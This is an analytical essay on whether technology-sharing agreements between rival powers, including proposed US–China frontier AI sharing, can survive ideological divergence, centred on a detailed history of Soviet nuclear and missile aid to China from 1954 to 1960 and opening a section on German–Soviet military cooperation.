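# Can technology-sharing agreements between rival powers on frontier AI survive ideological divergence?

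## What is shared, between whom, and what counts as survival

In a technology-sharing agreement, one state commits to giving another designs, equipment, training, access or research results that it could withhold. Governments mostly make such agreements with allies. Some have made them with rivals, or with friendly states that became rivals within a few years, as the Soviet Union did when it promised China a model of an atomic bomb in the 1950s. Some writers now want the United States and China to share artificial intelligence (AI), for instance through a joint laboratory.

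Suppose one of the two powers gave the other its best AI, and their political aims then drifted further apart. Whether the agreement would survive and what the receiver would keep if it failed are separate questions. An agreement can collapse and still leave the receiver with nearly everything of value, or it can stay in force for decades while very little is shared.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, narrows the term to those whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Under that definition, governments have the most reason to withhold the same models that are worth sharing.

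Rivals sometimes have reasons to share technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes several. Some risks cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. A state that leads in a technology may benefit from sharing part of it if that makes an accident on the other side less likely. Observing each other can reduce tension between rivals, and some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost more than one country wants to pay. But partners in a space station each contribute something, while a frontier model would more likely pass from the leading state to the one behind. The paper notes that a leader may refuse to cooperate because its rival could gain relative to it.

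### What the giver can take back

Rival powers share five kinds of things under these agreements. The kinds differ mainly in what the giver can still do if it regrets the deal.

Finished equipment, such as an aircraft or a rack of AI chips, stays with the receiver, because the giver can hardly take it back short of war. But it eventually wears out, and the receiver's engineers may or may not manage to copy it before then.

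Sharing supplies and components gives the supplier more leverage. Spare parts, reactor fuel and next year's chips arrive in batches, so the supplier can withhold the next one, and an air force without spare parts will soon be unable to fly its aircraft. The damage depends on the receiver's stockpile and on whether it can buy the same thing elsewhere.

Whoever sends written designs abroad cannot take them back and can only decline to send more. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes two scholars of technology, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define such explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files.

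A design alone is often not enough. Tacit knowledge is skill that people pick up by working together and never fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that it was crucial to building the bomb. If all design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, they argue, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. They recall in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, because designing the weapon would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated. A giver can call its engineers home but cannot remove what their pupils have learned. Timing therefore matters, because if the engineers leave early, the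 receiver may hold drawings that nobody there can fully use.

Under hosted access, the giver keeps the technology at home and lets the receiver use it remotely. This arrangement has little precedent among weapons but is ordinary commercial practice in AI. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model, a process called inference. A company that offers hosted access runs inference on its own machines and sends back only the answers. A government can end this access within hours, but the receiver keeps the answers it already has and can train its own model on them. This technique, called distillation, reproduces some of the original model's abilities without the weights leaving the giver's computers.

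Weights fit awkwardly among the five because they can be copied as easily as a written design, yet they work on arrival, like finished equipment. Using them takes far less apprenticeship than using a set of bomb drawings. A state that hands over weights gives up almost all control over that model, but it can keep the training data, the training code and the expertise of the laboratory that made it. A receiver cut off at that point would have a working model but no assured way to build its successor.

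### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many of the precedents for sharing decisive technology are nuclear, but AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is software, it has uses across the whole economy, private firms dominate its development, it moves very fast, and governments disagree about its risks in a way that they did not about nuclear risks after Hiroshima. Drawing on the literature on computing hardware, she adds that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

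How easily a technology can be copied probably matters most for sharing. A state that received a bomb design in the 1950s still had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which took years and large factories. A file of model weights can be copied with almost no effort, and the receiver can pass it on to others just as easily. The receiver still needs compute to run the model, which is one reason proposals for AI agreements so often address chips.

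Wide civilian use of frontier AI makes a promise of peaceful use hard to check, since the same model may serve both a hospital and military planners. It also leads the receiver's economy to depend on the shared model, so a threat to withdraw hosted access puts more pressure on the receiver than a threat to stop sending warhead parts would.

Frontier models also become outdated faster than nuclear weapon designs. A bomb built to a 1957 design would still destroy a city, whereas other models usually overtake a frontier model within months. The value of a single transfer of weights therefore declines, and a supplier that releases a new model every few months keeps some leverage even over a partner with copies of all the old ones. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid keeps that ability when a better model appears, even if defenders improve in the meantime.

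The older cases are still useful. Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson, and the way governments behave when they regret sharing a technology may apply to AI better than the physics does. Sharing is also more complicated where private companies own the best models, because a government that promises to share them must first obtain them or persuade the owners.

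### Ideology, interests and changes of ruler

The political scientist Mark Haas defines ideology as "leaders' preferences for ordering the political world." These include preferences for elected or authoritarian government and for a capitalist or socialist economy (Haas 2012, *Ideologies and International Relations*). Ideological divergence, then, is a disagreement over the principles for governing states or ordering the world. It may be growing, or it may have lasted for decades, as it has between Washington and Beijing.

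Two governments with identical principles can still have clashing interests, as when both want the same island or export market. In practice, interests and ideology are hard to separate, because leaders partly use ideology to decide what threatens them. According to Haas, the further apart two governments are in principle, the more each assumes the worst about the other's intentions and fears that the other's example will encourage opponents at home. Haas (2012), in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*, therefore warns against treating ideology and interests as opposites. Saying that a government acted from interest may leave open how far ideology shaped that interest.

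A change of regime replaces the institutions of government, with or without a change of ideology. The new regime may keep or renounce its predecessor's agreements. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) gives two Russian examples. The Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances in 1917, while the Russian government undertook in 1991 to honour the Soviet Union's agreements.

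A change of leader is a smaller shift still, and it has little effect on the arms trade. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, compared changes of leader in receiving countries with those countries' orders for major weapons between 1950 and 2022. Existing suppliers did not lose orders after a change, even where a different ruling coalition took over or one person held most of the power, the cases in which Mehrl most expected losses. In the most demanding version of the test, a new ruling coalition lowered the probability of an order by 1.5 percent, which Mehrl considers negligible. Individual suppliers do leave, however. After the coup in Myanmar in February 2021, Russia and China kept supplying weapons, while Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam no longer appear in the record as suppliers.

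Mehrl suggests that suppliers keep selling to maintain their influence over the new rulers. If so, the finding applies to equipment that needs parts and service, since these give the supplier influence. It applies much less to a design or a file of weights, and most of the sales in the study were not between rivals.

Leaders can also change a state's ideology without changing its regime. *The Ideological Peace* (2026), a preprint, separates beliefs about how a government should make policy from beliefs about what policy should achieve. It reports that people see foreign countries as less threatening when those countries share their left-wing or right-wing outlook. Leaders may judge differently from the public, but the finding is a reason not to equate ideology with the difference between democracy and dictatorship.

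The state giving the technology can change two of its assessments even if no one's principles change. One is its judgement of the other side's leaders, including their intentions and prudence. In March 1939 the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, explaining to his sister Ida why he opposed an alliance with Moscow, wrote of "the most profound distrust of Russia." Haas treats the letter as evidence of ideology's influence, and Chamberlain did complain that Soviet motives had little to do with liberty. But he also accused Moscow of wanting to set everyone else at odds, and a government can suspect a partner of that whatever the partner's ideology.

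The other assessment is a government's estimate of who is ahead in a technology and by how much. Bucknall and colleagues write of a state that leads "or is perceived to be" leading, and perception matters because a mistaken estimate can stop a delivery as surely as a correct one. It is less clear how the estimate affects a government's willingness to share. A government that thinks it is far ahead may feel safe enough to share, or it may see no reason to.

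### Four tests of survival

How long an agreement lasted is a poor measure of whether it survived, because a short one may have done its job. Leeds and Savun followed 304 bilateral alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. A party violated or abandoned 105 of them, the partners renegotiated 75, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. Another 47 ran to their agreed end, and the rest were still running in 2001 or had been replaced by a new treaty with the same obligations. The 47 that ran to their agreed end had the shortest average life of any group.

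Four tests say more:

- The giver makes the deliveries it promised.
- The parties renew the agreement, or replace it with one that keeps the sharing going.
- The agreement outlasts a crisis, such as a war scare or a coup, in which one side had good reason to stop.
- The receiver does not turn the shared technology against the giver.

Each of these can mislead. Deliveries lag behind politics. Mehrl cites helicopters that Britain ordered in 1995 but received in 2001 because they needed adapting for special forces. Equipment that arrives after a quarrel may therefore show only that nobody cancelled an old contract. An agreement may not be renewed because the parties have become hostile or because its work is finished. If an agreement has never been through a crisis, there is little evidence that it would survive one, and theorists differ over what to expect. Engelsberg Ideas' *Regime change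 and the breaking of alliances* contrasts a school that regards alliances as fragile, because they rest on shifting calculations of power, with one that expects them to grow stronger as joint institutions and habits build up.

The hardest test is whether the receiver uses the technology against the giver, because it continues after the agreement ends. The danger fades as a stock of spare parts runs down, but it may never fully fade if designs were shared.

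### How to tell whether ideology caused a break

If two governments disagreed as deeply when they signed an agreement as when they broke it off, the disagreement alone cannot explain why it ended when it did. Something else must have changed, or the old disagreement must have begun to matter more. Haas (2021) argues in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* that the prospects of alliances between ideological enemies depend partly on regime vulnerability, meaning how easily a state could undergo ideological change at home. A government that comes to fear such change may break with a partner whose ideology it had tolerated for years.

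There are also many other explanations to check against the dates. Leeds and Savun find that alliances are more likely to end early after a member's power or domestic institutions change markedly, the outside threat falls, or a member finds a new ally. Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, points to changed perceptions of threat, new means of self-protection and doubts about a partner's reliability. Most of these can occur without any change in ideology.

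Leeds and Savun observe that each former partner wants to blame the other, so the reasons given in private are better evidence than those given in public. Letters and minutes are biased too, but their writers had less need to impress an audience. In one letter, the French prime minister Léon Blum told his ambassador in Moscow that fear of communism was cancelling out the fear of Germany and paralysing cooperation. This is very direct evidence of an ideological obstacle, but it concerns an alliance that failed to form, which is different from a decision to break off deliveries already under way.

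The most useful check is to compare cases in which sharing continued despite ideological differences with cases in which partners with a shared ideology fell out. Haas grants that fierce ideological rivals have often cooperated on security, and claims only that ideology delays such partnerships or ends them early. Imperial Russia is an example of delay. According to Haas, the tsars resisted an alliance with republican France for many years, despite strong strategic reasons for one, because they feared its effect on Russian society, but they eventually signed. Walt gives ideology even less weight in *The origins of alliances*, concluding from Middle Eastern diplomacy between 1955 and 1979 that threat mattered more in the choice of allies. *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War* criticizes Haas for neglecting regimes that profess the same ideas and still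 see each other as dangers.

Nobody has established how strong strategic reasons must be before they override ideology, and Haas admits to having struggled with the question. Without such a threshold, either view can explain almost any single break after the fact, so the cases that count most are those in which ideology and strategic advantage pulled in opposite directions.

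## Soviet nuclear and missile aid to China, 1954–1960

On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build an atomic bomb. The two countries were formal allies, both governed by communist parties. Less than three years later the last Soviet nuclear specialists went home. The promised model bomb never arrived, and China tested its own bomb on 16 October 1964.

The Soviet Union and China shared an ideology but still fell out, so the case tests how much ideological difference can explain. Shen and Xia reconstruct it in *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012) from Chinese foreign ministry files, Russian documents and interviews with participants. Accounts of some of the best-known episodes still rely on memoirs, including those of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who had a reputation to defend.

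### Civilian aid and its military purpose

Khrushchev's predecessor, Joseph Stalin, was willing to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons but not to share the secrets of making them. Mao Zedong, China's leader, wanted weapons of his own, and told Khrushchev so when he visited Beijing in October 1954. The request surprised Khrushchev, who replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that a nuclear programme would use up money the country needed for its economy. But Khrushchev was still competing with colleagues for Stalin's place and wanted Mao's goodwill, so he offered a small research reactor on which Chinese staff could train.

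The Soviet Union soon offered China more help. In January 1955 the two governments agreed that Soviet geologists would help China look for uranium, with China keeping what it needed and selling the rest to the Soviet Union. In April Moscow agreed to help China build a research reactor of 6,500 to 10,000 kilowatts and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. It would also supply the fuel and train the staff. In March 1956 eleven socialist countries agreed to found a joint nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half of the costs and China a fifth.

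The aid was officially peaceful, but Chinese leaders had approved a weapons programme at a meeting on 15 January 1955, two days before Moscow publicly announced its offer. Mao told the meeting that China would succeed with or without Soviet help. Moscow had good reason to know that China wanted nuclear weapons. Shen and Xia cite the memoirs of Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, who recalled that the Chinese repeatedly said their main purpose was to learn to extract material for a bomb. The Soviet government declined to respond.

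Civilian research also trained people who later worked on weapons. Wang Ganchang, a leading Chinese physicist, worked at Dubna from September 1956 and was its vice director from January 1959 to February 1960. He remembered that his Soviet colleagues told the Chinese whatever they did not know. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Wang led the experimental side of China's work on the bomb. In Beijing, about a dozen specialists under Evgeny Vorobyev taught Chinese staff to work with enriched uranium and plutonium, either of which can be used to make a bomb. The Institute of Physics grew enormously during Vorobyev's stay. It had about 60 nuclear physicists when he arrived in May 1957 and, by Shen and Xia's count, 6,000 when he left in November 1959, though the second figure probably includes many people with far less training.

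### The agreement of October 1957

Moscow was more cautious about missiles, which were harder to present as civilian. In August 1956 Beijing asked for help in building a whole missile industry. Moscow offered some teachers, some manuals and places for 50 students, which left Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the missile programme, "very disappointed." An accord in March 1957 added two sample R-1 missiles, Soviet versions of Germany's wartime V-2 rocket.

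Three months later Khrushchev survived a challenge from senior colleagues, whom the party's Central Committee then expelled. On 5 July he sent a deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, to China to sound out Mao, who gave his support. In June Nie had asked for help with bombs and missiles, and Arkhipov had said he needed to wait for instructions from Moscow. When Beijing asked again in July, Arkhipov replied on the 22nd that the Soviet government was willing.

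The agreement that followed in October covered a complete atomic industry, including research on the bomb and its production. The Soviet Union would supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. It would sell China equipment for enriching uranium, which means concentrating the rare form of the metal that a bomb needs, and provide an initial supply of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that the equipment processes. It would also provide sample missiles and their technical documents by the end of 1961, help design a test site and train people to carry out a test. During the negotiations Moscow refused to hand over material on nuclear-powered submarines. Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior Soviet trade official, told Nie that the Soviet Union had never offered such an agreement before.

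A supplementary agreement of 29 September 1958 specified the individual projects and set 1959 or 1960 as the time for finishing them.

The officials who carried out the cooperation argued mostly about practical matters. Historian Austin Jersild, who translated minutes of Soviet–Chinese meetings from September and October 1957 for the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, notes that they discussed the weaknesses of Soviet technology, the quality of the blueprints, money, and how far China should rely on itself, but tended not to discuss Marxist ideology. Wang Yi, of the Chinese General Staff, told his hosts that the "best alternative" would be for them simply to provide a guided missile that could carry an atomic bomb. Neither government stopped the deliveries over these disputes.

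### What the Soviet Union delivered

The first missiles came quickly. On 20 December 1957, two trains with a total of 60 cars reached the Chinese border station of Manzhouli, carrying R-2 missiles and their equipment. Moscow assigned 103 specialists to teach the Chinese how to use them. Jersild instead dates the shipment to January 1958 and puts the number of missiles at two. The R-2 was an improved V-2 that the Soviet forces had already retired. Qian Xuesen, the American-trained engineer who headed China's missile academy, told the soldiers that it was not advanced but would serve as a teaching tool and save them wasted effort. When the course ended in July 1958, it had trained 1,357 soldiers to handle surface-to-surface missiles.

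Four sets of anti-aircraft missiles and 95 more specialists followed in November 1958. One set went to Qian's academy for copying. In October 1959 a Chinese battalion shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance aircraft over Beijing, and the commander of the Chinese air force credited the Soviet advisers' teaching.

The 7,000-kilowatt research reactor and a 1.2-metre cyclotron were ready in 1958. Shen and Xia at one point date the handover to September 1957, but the newspaper they cite is from 28 September 1958, and *China's Nuclear Programme* also dates the reactor's completion to that month. It adds that Soviet engineers supervised the construction and debugged the equipment but never provided the initial designs that Moscow had promised. China thus had a working reactor but lacked papers that would have helped its engineers learn how to design another.

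Counts of the Soviet specialists vary widely. Yuan Chenglong, a former vice minister, recalled more than 1,000 at the ministry responsible for the bomb. A Russian source puts the number who assisted the nuclear programme at 640. Chinese researchers count 233 who came between July 1955 and the end of 1959 for the initial design and construction of nuclear plants, while about 260 Chinese received training in this work in the two countries. The counts of specialists probably cover different groups, since the lowest includes only those who worked on design or construction. In 1958 alone the Soviet atomic administration sent 111 experts, and 43 geologists came to look for nuclear raw materials.

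The Soviet Union had promised to help China with 30 nuclear projects. According to Shen and Xia, nine were complete in September 1960, after the Soviet specialists had left, and nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Design work was complete or nearly complete for sixteen of the 30, and equipment supply was at that stage for thirteen. Chinese engineers had not yet mastered the key technology in many of the unfinished plants, and they often had to start over.

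### How Moscow kept its lead

The Soviet Union limited the risk of sharing by teaching China an old bomb design. In 1958 Nikolay Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet atomic ministry, told specialists bound for China to explain how to produce an atomic bomb. But higher authorities allowed each specialist to lecture only on the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb they had been responsible for, and Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced device.

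The lectures still covered a good deal. Victor Gavrilov explained the general physics of the bomb, especially the blast wave and the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. Evgeny Negin, a leading designer at the main Soviet weapons laboratory, described the explosive charge and the principles behind it. Nikolay Maslov drew the charge inside its casing and explained what the automatic devices around it did. The lecturers later believed the Chinese got everything they wanted within the limits Moscow had set.

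By 1958 the Soviet Union was testing hydrogen bombs, so a China with the 1951 design would have stayed well behind it. Sharing the older design would have preserved the Soviet lead, but it would have done less to protect Soviet cities from a Chinese nuclear attack.

Moscow placed similar limits on its missile specialists. Before Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev left for China in autumn 1959, the commander of the Soviet rocket forces, Mitrofan Nedelin, told him to lecture only on equipment that the Chinese already had. If in doubt, he was to ask Moscow over a special line at the embassy. When he asked, after a disagreement over whether he could go beyond tactical missiles, Nedelin told him not to answer Chinese questions at all. Other advisers received no instructions about what they could disclose and were cautious. A 1957 report to the Soviet leadership described some who fell silent or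 told the Chinese things already in the newspapers.

Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, of China's National University of Defense Technology, found that the restrictions varied by field. The Soviet Union transferred advanced technology for the research reactor, but not for the gaseous diffusion plant used to enrich uranium or the diffusion barrier inside it. Nie complained that it wanted China to copy its third-line or outdated equipment. Khrushchev later claimed he had kept no secrets from the Chinese, but Shen and Xia call this an exaggeration.

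### How the aid ended

As late as 24 April 1958, Khrushchev wrote to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that he had put an agency in charge of supplying the bomb model and would have the matter settled quickly. That summer the two governments quarrelled over Soviet plans for a joint naval radio station and a joint submarine fleet. On 23 August China began shelling Jinmen, an island near its coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held with American support.

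Beijing had not consulted Moscow. Khrushchev later complained to Mao that the Soviet Union, China's own ally, did not know what China would do the next day. He still had to stand by China, and during the crisis the Soviet government issued two public statements extending its nuclear protection to China. An action Moscow had no say in could now have drawn it into a war with the United States.

In the air fighting, Taiwanese aircraft fired several Sidewinders, new American heat-seeking missiles, and one landed on Chinese territory without exploding. Soviet advisers reported the find, and Moscow, after years of supplying China with technology, asked to examine the missile. The Chinese did not answer at first, then said they were studying it themselves. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of materials on the R-12, a much longer-ranged missile than the R-2. When the Chinese handed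 over the Sidewinder several months later, it was badly reassembled and its heat-sensing element was missing. Soviet officials suspected either carelessness or theft.

Meanwhile, the bomb model did not arrive. Soviet officials first asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom, then found its security inadequate, and finally approved it. In October 1958 they again promised delivery. By one account in a Russian journal, the model and its documents sat under guard in two or three sealed railway cars for about six months while nobody gave an order to send or unload them. Finally, an official of the atomic ministry telephoned the party leadership to ask for a decision.

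The Soviet party leadership announced the decision in a letter to the Chinese leadership on 20 June 1959. The Soviet leaders explained that negotiators in Geneva had agreed with the United States and Britain on most articles of a nuclear test ban. They argued that the talks might collapse if the West learned that Moscow was giving China a sample weapon and its design. They added that China needed at least two more years to produce material for a bomb and would have no use for the design until then. In the meantime, Soviet experts would concentrate on helping China build its nuclear industry, and the two sides would decide later what to do next.

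Shen and Xia take this as a warning, since Moscow continued other military aid. In February 1959 it had agreed to sell China five types of naval vessel and two types of missile, along with blueprints and devices for 51 types of equipment. In September 1959, after the letter, Khrushchev signed an order sending six specialists to Chinese defence research institutes. In the Nuclear Museum's harsher account, Khrushchev had decided in May 1959 that the transfer of atomic secrets should "under no circumstances" continue. Both accounts can be right if he meant to withhold only the bomb's design.

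China received little Soviet nuclear aid after the two leaderships quarrelled in October 1959. By February 1960 the Chinese embassy in Moscow was reporting that the Soviet side ignored, delayed or refused every request concerning nuclear weapons. In March the Soviet Communist Party tightened its secrecy rules for scientists working abroad, and in June it recalled all its experts from China's Institute of Atomic Energy. The five specialists installing equipment at the Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant left on 8 July, and by 23 August every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone. They took important blueprints, although some left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues.

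### Why Moscow gave the aid and why it stopped

Shen and Xia attribute the aid to Khrushchev's weakness at home. They argue that he gave China nuclear technology in return for Mao's backing both in 1954, when he was fighting for the leadership, and in 1957, when he had only just kept it. The timing fits this well, especially Moscow's favourable answer of July 1957, which came within weeks of the leadership crisis. But the evidence is circumstantial. Shen and Xia "strongly believe" that Khrushchev personally decided to reward Mao, but they cite no statement by him saying so. Moscow had also signed an agreement on China's atomic industry in August 1956 and the first missile accord in March 1957, before the challenge to Khrushchev. Shen and Xia attribute the missile accord largely to China's help during the Polish and Hungarian crises of October 1956.

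Victor Gobarev, whose 1999 article Shen and Xia set out to revise, gives more weight to Khrushchev's beliefs. He describes Khrushchev as the last romantic believer in world socialist revolution, who regarded China as the Soviet Union's most important ally. In this account, Khrushchev shared the technology out of conviction and stopped when he realized that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union.

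Khrushchev refused China weapons aid in 1954 and agreed to it in 1957. Political need explains this change better than conviction does, unless his belief in world revolution had grown firmer in between. But the need was partly ideological. Mao's approval helped Khrushchev against other Soviet politicians because they all belonged to one communist movement, in which the Chinese party had great influence. A foreign leader outside the movement could hardly have helped him in this way.

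The two accounts also differ over why the aid ended. In Gobarev's account, Khrushchev feared that he was arming a future enemy. Roland Timerbaev, writing in PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol (Nuclear Control) Digest No. 8* (1998), thought Khrushchev feared that China would drag the Soviet Union into a conflict with the West. In 1958 Khrushchev had much better grounds for the second fear, because the shelling of Jinmen had just shown how China could do this. Shen and Xia likewise argue that the crisis convinced him that Mao was too belligerent to handle nuclear weapons responsibly. They add that Khrushchev's position at home was by then secure, so he no longer needed to give aid in return for Mao's support.

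This second point deserves at least as much weight as the first. China had also shelled Jinmen in September 1954, and the United States had responded with nuclear threats. Soviet leaders were worried then too, yet within weeks Khrushchev offered Mao a reactor. In 1954, however, Zhou had told Soviet leaders in advance that China was preparing a campaign against Taiwan, while in 1958 Beijing did not tell them its plans. Khrushchev also needed Mao in 1954 but no longer did by 1958. Because both conditions had changed, comparing the two crises cannot show how much each one mattered.

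The crisis did not immediately stop Soviet aid either. Moscow signed the supplementary nuclear agreement on 29 September 1958, while the shelling continued, and the anti-aircraft missiles arrived two months later. Officials may have been carrying out plans that Khrushchev already regretted. According to his son Sergei, Khrushchev consulted the minister for atomic weapons after the crisis and concluded that China might still have a sample R-12, but that he would have to reconsider the bomb model. He thought that if relations did not improve, China should master atomic technology "the later the better." The Sidewinder quarrel gave further reason for distrust in this period, but its importance is hard to judge because the claim that it led to the cancellation relies heavily on Khrushchev's memoirs.

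Soviet leaders gave the test-ban talks as their official reason, and the talks were more than a pretext. But Moscow had already been proposing a ban before the October 1957 agreement. On 4 April 1958 Khrushchev informed Zhou that the Soviet Union had halted its own tests and asked for China's support, and only twenty days later he promised rapid action on the bomb model. He evidently thought he could pursue both. By June 1959 the negotiators in Geneva had made progress, so the discovery of a Soviet bomb in China would have done Moscow more harm. That may explain the timing of the letter, but not why Moscow went on to recall engineers from plants whose work the letter had promised to support.

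Mao's remarks about nuclear war are the clearest test of whether his beliefs alone could stop the aid. In November 1957, a month after the agreement, he told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. The speech shocked Khrushchev, but the R-2 missiles arrived the following month, and Shen and Xia find that nuclear aid continued smoothly for about a year.

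Moscow had heard such views before it signed. Jersild quotes the Chinese ambassador telling a Soviet official in early 1955 that, in Mao's opinion, China could withstand 100 million or more casualties in an American nuclear attack. Mao told the Soviet ambassador much the same in May 1956, arguing that even a great loss of population need not destroy a nation. Mao's views on nuclear war therefore cannot by themselves explain why aid stopped in 1959. They may have mattered more after he took a military risk without warning his ally, because Khrushchev could no longer dismiss them as talk. Reacting in November 1957 may also have been too risky for Khrushchev, who had dismissed his defence minister only weeks earlier. After the break, Soviet diplomats compiled lists of Chinese statements on the usefulness of nuclear war, but these lists are better evidence of how Moscow justified the withdrawal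 than of why it began.

Differences of doctrine were also older than the agreement. According to Jersild, Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West made the Chinese suspicious from the start. His denunciation of Stalin in February 1956 came a year and a half before Moscow promised China the bomb. In 1958 Khrushchev held that China's conduct in the Taiwan Strait violated the principle of coexistence that communist parties had endorsed in Moscow the year before. His judgement of Mao was therefore partly ideological, although his immediate complaint was that an ally had run a grave risk without asking.

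Ideology is most explicit in the Chinese documents of 1960. In a confidential report to Mao on 3 July, Nie wrote that China should not expect help with science and technology until the two sides had resolved their "political ideological differences." He also advised sending very few students to the Soviet Union, partly because "revisionist" ideas, the Chinese label for Soviet departures from communist doctrine, might corrupt them. This is the fear of contagion at home that Haas describes. But Nie was writing a year after the letter about the bomb model, so ideological hostility seems to have done more to widen the break than to start it.

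### What the cut-off cost China and Moscow

The Soviet withdrawal clearly delayed parts of the programme. Nine projects closed, and Chinese engineers had to solve design, equipment and installation problems on their own to build a plant for nuclear fuel elements. Shen and Xia conclude that the end of Soviet help might have slowed China considerably, but do not estimate by how much.

*China's Nuclear Programme* reports a study by Liu and Liu, who judge that China was still on course to test a bomb in 1964 or 1965 after Moscow broke its promise. Chinese plans from the time support this. In July 1959 the ministry in charge of the bomb gave itself three years for a breakthrough, five to master the technology and eight to have bombs in stock. The test came a little over five years later, so China kept to the schedule it drew up without Soviet help, but it might have moved faster with that help.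 The projects in the supplementary agreement were due to be completed by 1960, and in 1959 Soviet experts in China thought the country could have material for a bomb in as little as two years. A test in 1962 or 1963 is therefore conceivable with Soviet help, although such plans often slip even between partners on good terms.

Hecker takes the strongest position on China's resolve, arguing that the split helped put the weapons programme on a successful course that would have been unlikely had China kept relying on Soviet help. Some of the Chinese documents suggest the same. Nie admitted in his July 1960 report that Soviet aid had encouraged a habit of "blindly holding out our hands," and hoped the pressure would push China to develop its own science. Mao remarked two weeks later that Soviet technology would have been a difficult debt to repay. China code-named its first bomb 596, for June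 1959, when the Soviet letter was written.

But Chinese leaders had resolved to build the bomb long before Moscow cut off its aid. Mao had promised in January 1955 to succeed with or without help, and Nie had said the same about missiles in October 1956. Their defiance in 1960, both public and private, was also a way of making the best of a situation they could not change. The cut-off did change how they used their resources. In July 1961 the party leadership narrowed the programme and ordered other departments to transfer to the bomb ministry 86 senior scientific and industrial staff, 14 factory and mine directors and party secretaries, two technical schools and an experienced mining team. It might not have taken these from the rest of the economy while it could still expect help from Soviet engineers.

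Such an effort would have had far less to build on without the earlier aid. Jersild notes that Shen has called the 1964 test "impossible" without it. Khrushchev made a similar claim on 3 October 1964, thirteen days before the test, when he told visiting Japanese politicians that the Chinese could detonate a bomb because the Soviet Union had given them so much technology and equipment and had taught them how to build one. He had an interest in claiming the credit, but the plants and training from Moscow support his claim. By the time he changed his mind about supplying a model bomb, China had the trained staff and enough of the industry to do without it.

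Moscow also lost influence over what China did next. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal to deliver the model a "blunder," because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left the Soviet Union without leverage. The diplomatic record partly supports him. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China fully backed a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests in December 1957, two months after the agreement on the bomb. In October 1960, two months after the last specialists left, the Chinese foreign ministry rejected Khrushchev's call for complete disarmament. When the Soviet Union signed a limited test ban with the United States and Britain in 1963, Zhou called it a "huge swindle."

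Soviet leverage was weakening even while the aid continued. Arkhipov recalled that China did not answer a Soviet request in 1958 to support a ban on producing and testing nuclear weapons. When Moscow asked in 1959 about the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chinese replied that they expected Moscow to carry out its agreements and supply equipment for making the "final products." More deliveries might have earned some goodwill, but each would also have brought China closer to no longer needing Soviet help.

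The Soviet Union did retain one form of power over the programme. Its engineers had helped build the Chinese nuclear complex, so Moscow knew the precise location of every site. The Nuclear Museum reports that Beijing, fearing an attack, ordered a new secret centre for weapons design at Zitong, with many buildings underground. The last test of survival is whether the receiver turns the technology on the giver. China had not done so by its second nuclear detonation in May 1965, but that month Zhou told military officials to prepare for an American strike on China's nuclear plants in which the Soviet Union might take part.

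## German–Soviet military cooperation, 1922–1941

Germany and Soviet Russia restored normal relations in the Treaty of Rapallo of April 1922. Over the next eleven years the German army tested and practised with forbidden weapons on Soviet territory, and the Red Army gained German technology and training in return. The exchange lapsed in 1933, resumed after the two governments signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and ended when Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941.

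Unlike the Soviet Union and China, which started out as fellow communists, the German officers and the Bolsheviks were enemies before they cooperated. In January 1919 German generals helped their government crush a communist rising in Berlin, and the authorities arrested Karl Radek, a senior Bolshevik who had entered the country illegally to help the rebels. According to Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, the authorities later moved Radek from prison to a staff officer's home. There he met General Hans von Seeckt, who would soon command the army, and the two men agreed to send an unofficial envoy to Moscow.

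### What each side lacked

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army, the Reichswehr, to 100,000 men and barred Germany from producing aircraft, tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and poison gas. Allied inspectors oversaw the dismantling of its arms industry. Germany still had engineers and veterans who understood these weapons, but they had nowhere legal to practise. Seeckt wanted to put them to work before they lost their skills, the kind of loss MacKenzie and Spinardi describe for bomb designers.

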